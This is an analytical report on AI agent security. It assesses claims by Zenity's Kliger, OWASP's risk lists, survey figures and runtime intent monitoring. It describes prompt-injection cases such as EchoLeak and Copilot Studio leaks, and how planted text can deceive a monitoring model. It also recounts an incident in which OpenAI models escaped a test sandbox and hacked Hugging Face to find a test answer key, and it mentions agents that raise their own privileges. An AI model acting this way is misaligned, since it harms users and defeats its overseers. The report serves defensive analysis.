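This claim of Kliger's is an overstatement because the victim's permissions limit what an attacker can do, as do the agent's tools. Bargury was more exact when he told TechTarget that an attacker can do "whatever Copilot is able to do on your behalf". Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send emails on its own, which is why EchoLeak needed an elaborate way to get data out. The Copilot Studio agent could send emails, and one email was enough to extract dozens of customer records.

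How much these limits protect a company depends on which user is attacked. In one slide, Bargury mocks companies that call Copilot low-risk because only 100 users are trying it, when those users are the entire executive team. Mailboxes also often contain password-reset links and security codes. Varonis warns that an attacker who hijacks the assistant could use them to take over other accounts, including ones that Copilot can't reach.

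## Kliger's shift from prompts to agent actions, and the OWASP lists

Kliger's December 2024 article had already advised companies to check in real time that agents follow their proper instructions. In 2025 he made this his main argument. In the post that Zenity published after Microsoft's Build conference, he wrote that Zenity secures "the agent itself - not just the model, prompt, or output", and that its software steps in when agents "drift from expected outcomes".

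He was blunter in the Safety Detectives interview, which Zenity republished. "The real threat isn't the input," he said. "It's the agent's logic." By this he meant how agents reason, which tools they combine and why they act as they do. He compared prompt filters and data loss prevention software, which scans outgoing content for sensitive material, to a speed bump in front of a runaway train. He still called the filters "necessary, but nowhere near enough". He advised companies to record agents' decisions and tool use, to write limits on behaviour as rules that software can enforce, and to test whole tasks as well as single prompts.

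### The procurement agent

When the interviewer asked for an example of real damage, Kliger described a company that used an agent to automate purchasing. A vague prompt set off a series of calls to other programs, and the calls leaked sensitive supplier data. Kliger blamed the agent's autonomy, because nobody had defined how it could behave in different contexts.

He didn't name the company or the recipient of the data, or give the date or the wording of the prompt, so outsiders can't check the account. A simpler possible explanation is that the agent had access to more supplier data than its job required, the kind of configuration fault he had described in 2024.

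The story is plausible as an illustration. Zenity (2026) describes a similar case in which a procurement agent that should only research vendors sends one of them a real request for a quote. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes an agent that resolves IT tickets and can also reach the company's cloud settings. While trying to fix a problem, it changes those settings or raises its own privileges without permission. Neither example involves an attacker, so a prompt filter would have no malicious prompt to block.

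In Kliger's next example in the interview, the threat did arrive through the input. A hacker used a normal-looking email to take over an agent and steal financial information.

### The Hugging Face incident

In August 2026, Kliger told Gordon that Zenity examines what agents do behind the scenes to see "if they're deviating from their intent". To show why this mattered, he cited an incident OpenAI had recently disclosed. Two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, escaped a sealed testing environment through a vulnerability that gave them internet access. They then hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answer key to an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test. Kliger called this "an industry-defining moment" that showed the need to secure agents' actions as well as what people put into them.

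Gordon does not attribute the incident to prompt injection. The incident is stronger evidence than the procurement story, because OpenAI disclosed it and Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 logs the attacker left behind. It shows that agents can do serious harm without anyone planting an instruction. But these were models taking a hacking test at an AI lab, so the incident is little help in estimating how often a company's purchasing or support agent goes wrong.

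It also shows a difficulty with the phrase "deviating from their intent". According to the research firm Forrester's *Intent Is the New Epicenter of Agentic Security*, the models were pursuing an objective they had been given but broke the limits on how to reach it. Forrester therefore defines an agent's intent as a relationship between its objective, its constraints and the path it chooses over time. A monitor that checked only for the objective could have missed the problem.

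### How the new position fits the old one

The 2025 position on hijacked agents completes the 2024 one. If filters can't stop every hidden instruction, some agent will eventually follow one, and the damage will depend on what that agent can read, send and change.

In 2024 Kliger mostly traced leaks to careless settings and hijackings to attackers. His later examples also include agents that do harm because they misunderstand a request or choose a bad way to carry it out. Even a model that ignored every planted instruction could make these mistakes and send the unwanted request for a quote.

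Taken literally, though, "the real threat isn't the input" contradicts his own warnings about poisoned emails. It would also be poor advice on where to focus, since a simple input control, a list of permitted senders, would have kept strangers from reaching the Copilot Studio agent that leaked customer records. Zenity's own software still checks uploaded files and outside data for malicious instructions.

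### Where OWASP puts injection and agent behaviour

The OWASP category closest to Kliger's later concern is "excessive agency". OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as a vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever made the model malfunction. This covers both hijacked agents and agents that misread a vague prompt. OWASP attributes the problem to unnecessary tool functions, unnecessary permissions, and too much freedom to act without approval.

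OWASP covers these risks in two series of lists. The list for language-model applications treats the model as a component of a program, while the list for agentic applications, first published in December 2025, treats it as an actor with tools and memory. The table gives each risk's position in both lists, with the closest entries shown for the agentic list because it divides the subject differently.

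| Risk | Language-model list, 2025 | Language-model list, 2026 | Agentic list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1, as part of "agent goal hijack" |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | No separate entry |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Several entries, including tool misuse (2), identity and privilege abuse (3) and rogue agents (10) |

The 2026 edition kept all ten risks from 2025 but reordered them and renamed one. It also widened the entry on prompt injection, which, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), now covers instructions hidden in images, audio or video, instructions that persist in an agent's memory, and the damage that a hijacked agent can do.

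Even the list for agents starts with an attacker changing the agent's goal. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) illustrates that entry with EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw in which a planted email extracted data. The list ends with rogue agents, which conceal what they do or act on goals of their own. OWASP thus takes agent behaviour as seriously as Kliger does, but it doesn't treat the input as a lesser threat.

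### What the rankings rest on

Earlier editions of the language-model list relied on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents. According to ReversingLabs (2026), the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, and 6,639 of them had enough detail for automatic classifiers to sort them by risk. Invicti reports that the practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

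Prompt injection's first place rests mainly on expert opinion, since it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low incident count to good defence. "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," the OWASP document says, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. That may be right, but the low count can't confirm it, because attacks that are rare or go unnoticed would also leave few records.

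The incidents better support Kliger's broader claim that agents can do harm without an attacker. Misinformation, false or misleading output that people or programs act on, ranked near the bottom of the practitioners' vote but near the top of the incident record. Invicti calls this the widest gap in the list. Its example is a coding assistant that invents a vulnerability and files an urgent ticket, wasting three hours of an engineer's time. With more authority, such an agent might change the software. Misinformation rose only from ninth to seventh because of the weight given to the vote.

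The agentic list has a different basis. OWASP (2025) says it took more than a year's work, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies, and was then reviewed by an expert board. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite real incidents to illustrate many entries but give no counts, so the list's order does not show how often each failure happens.

### Zenity's part in the lists

Bargury was on the expert board that reviewed the agentic list. Kyriakos "Rock" Lambros, Zenity's director of AI standards and governance, co-leads the language-model list, according to OWASP's *Rock Lambrose*. Zenity discloses this role in an article explaining how its product addresses the 2026 list, and says there that OWASP endorses no vendor.

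Other security companies also take part. Steve Wilson, who founded the language-model list, works for Exabeam, and Keren Katz, who co-leads the agentic list, works for Tenable. Their involvement makes it harder for one company to dictate a ranking, although vendors as a group gain from attention to agent security. Kliger's colleagues helped write and review the lists, so OWASP's agreement with him does not independently confirm his views.

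The incident data offers some check, but people can choose which parts of it to stress. In OWASP (2026), Bargury identifies excessive agency as the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record "agree most clearly". Invicti says the same about excessive agency, but also calls sensitive information disclosure the only entry on which expert opinion and the record fully agree. That would support Kliger's older worry about leaks at least as much as his newer one about agent behaviour.

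### How runtime monitoring judges an action

Suppose a company uses Copilot Studio to build an agent that compares office suppliers. A user asks it to "sort out the chairs", and the agent drafts an email asking one supplier for a quote and attaches the company's budget. Before the agent can use its email tool, Copilot Studio passes the prompt and the proposed action to Zenity's software, which can return a decision to block the email.

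The software can judge the action by fixed rules or by an intent check. If a rule forbids this agent to email anyone outside the company, the software blocks the message regardless of why the agent wrote it. An intent check uses a language model to judge whether the action fits the agent's purpose. Here, the model would have to judge whether requesting a quote is part of comparing suppliers.

An intent check may come too late to stop the email. Zenity's article says these checks run asynchronously, which suggests that the agent doesn't wait for their results. The article acknowledges more generally that an alert only "documents the loss" if it is raised after data has left.

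Blocking also depends on the platform. Zenity can block actions in Copilot Studio, Microsoft Foundry and several coding agents. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, Salesforce's Agentforce and Google's Gemini Enterprise, it can only detect problems and review settings. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the product Kliger discussed most in 2024, and the one in which his colleagues swapped the bank details. Where blocking is available, each rule only reports violations until the customer switches on blocking for it.

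### When the monitor misjudges intent

Judging an agent's intent is hard when its purpose is unclear. The prompt in Kliger's procurement story was vague, so a monitor would have had little to compare the agent's actions with. It might have let the leak through as a normal part of purchasing. A stricter monitor might have stopped legitimate orders along with the leak. Zenity's article gives no rates for missed attacks or false alarms, which a buyer would need to judge the product.

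An attacker can also try to deceive the monitor. If the monitoring model reads a planted email claiming that the finance department has approved the release of a price list, it may treat the claim as true, as the agent did. Keeping the email from the monitor avoids this but gives the monitor less context. Zenity's article mentions that the company's researchers have recently attacked guardrails designed to catch prompt injection.

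An intent check is also unlikely to flag the wire transfer to a false account, because the user asked for the payment.

Fixed limits avoid much of this difficulty because they don't depend on reading intent. A ban on outside email holds however persuasive the planted text is. OWASP's 2025 entry advises developers to enforce such limits through permissions in the systems an agent uses, and not to let a language model decide what the agent may do. In OWASP's example, a malicious email tricks a mail-summarising assistant into searching the user's inbox and forwarding sensitive information. The developer can prevent this by giving the assistant a tool that can only read mail, granting it read-only access to the account, or requiring the user to press "send". OWASP lists logging and monitoring separately, among measures that limit damage but don't prevent it.

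Fixed limits have weaknesses too. Someone has to write them in advance. A purchasing agent that must email suppliers can't work under a total ban on email, and a rule could restrict it to approved addresses, but it might still send one supplier's prices to another. Limits can also have holes, as when the models escaped from their sealed environment in the Hugging Face incident.

The training organisation SANS adds that a compromised agent can pass every standard identity check, with valid credentials, a trusted device and a normal network address. An intent check can help detect such cases, but it is a poor substitute for removing access the agent doesn't need. A person should still approve payments and other actions that are hard to undo.

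In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 11% of respondents said they automatically block an agent's action when it exceeds its scope. 38% said they require human approval, and 24% said they require a log entry.

### How often agents exceed their scope

Kliger's main figures on agent behaviour come from a different survey, described in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). The alliance ran it online in September and November 2025 and received 445 responses from IT and security professionals. Zenity commissioned and paid for the study and helped write the questions. The alliance's staff analysed the answers.

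The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations have had agents exceed their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes". It also reports that 47% had a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and 58% said that detection and response took five hours or longer.

In the press release, Kliger said that such violations were "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". He probably derived this from the 8% who said that agents never exceed their permissions, which leaves 92%. But respondents who didn't answer "never" don't necessarily see violations routinely. The 8% and the 53% account for 61% of responses, and the other 39% could include people who answered "rarely" or didn't know, as well as some who see violations often.

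The answers are also estimates. Only 16% of respondents had high confidence in their ability to detect threats specific to agents, so they could have missed violations or mistaken ordinary errors for them. The published figures don't separate hijacked agents from agents that made mistakes on their own.

Unless an agent breaks through a technical barrier, it can do only what its actual permissions allow, so an agent that exceeds its "intended permissions" has often received too much access. The survey therefore supports tighter permissions at least as much as it supports runtime monitoring.

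### Two rival views

Gidi Cohen, chief executive of the security company Bonfy.AI, thinks the industry focuses too much on prompts and models and too little on data. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agents are moving sensitive data. Do you know where?*, he warned that even a perfectly configured agent could send customer data out through a plugin it is allowed to use. He wants companies to control which documents an agent can draw on, to inspect what passes between its tools, and to check its output before anyone receives it.

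Cohen's approach addresses a problem that action limits can miss. In the office benchmark by Fu and colleagues, agents leaked secrets in messages they were supposed to write, so the fault was in the content, not the choice of action. The approach helps less when an agent deletes a file or pays the wrong account, since neither requires confidential data to leave the company.

Part of Cohen's remedy also depends on the agent following its prompt. Bonfy sells a service that an agent can call to check whether content is safe to share, and in Cohen's example the instruction to call it is in the agent's prompt. A successful injection might override that instruction. Cohen has the same commercial interest as Kliger, and their products overlap because Zenity also scans for sensitive data.

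The other view is that companies mostly need to extend their existing security practices. TechRadar's *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition* recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named owner, specific permissions and an expiry date. Vinay Patel, Zendesk's chief security officer, told TechRadar that records should show both the person who authorised an action and the agent that carried it out. That would fix the fault Kliger described in 2024, when plugins logged every action under their builder's name. SecurityWeek also favours treating AI as an identity, and warns that buying a separate tool for each new AI risk adds complexity that often helps attackers.

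Much of Kliger's advice is familiar, although he told Safety Detectives that security teams were applying "old playbooks to a brand-new problem". He recommends recording activity, enforcing written policies and securing agents like "autonomous microservices" (microservices are the small, independent programs that make up many modern applications). OWASP's remedies for excessive agency rely on equally old principles, such as granting only necessary access and checking every request. The newer difficulty is that an agent chooses its own steps and can combine permitted actions in ways nobody planned. Runtime monitoring may help with that, but a company can remove much of the risk beforehand with controls it already knows how to use.
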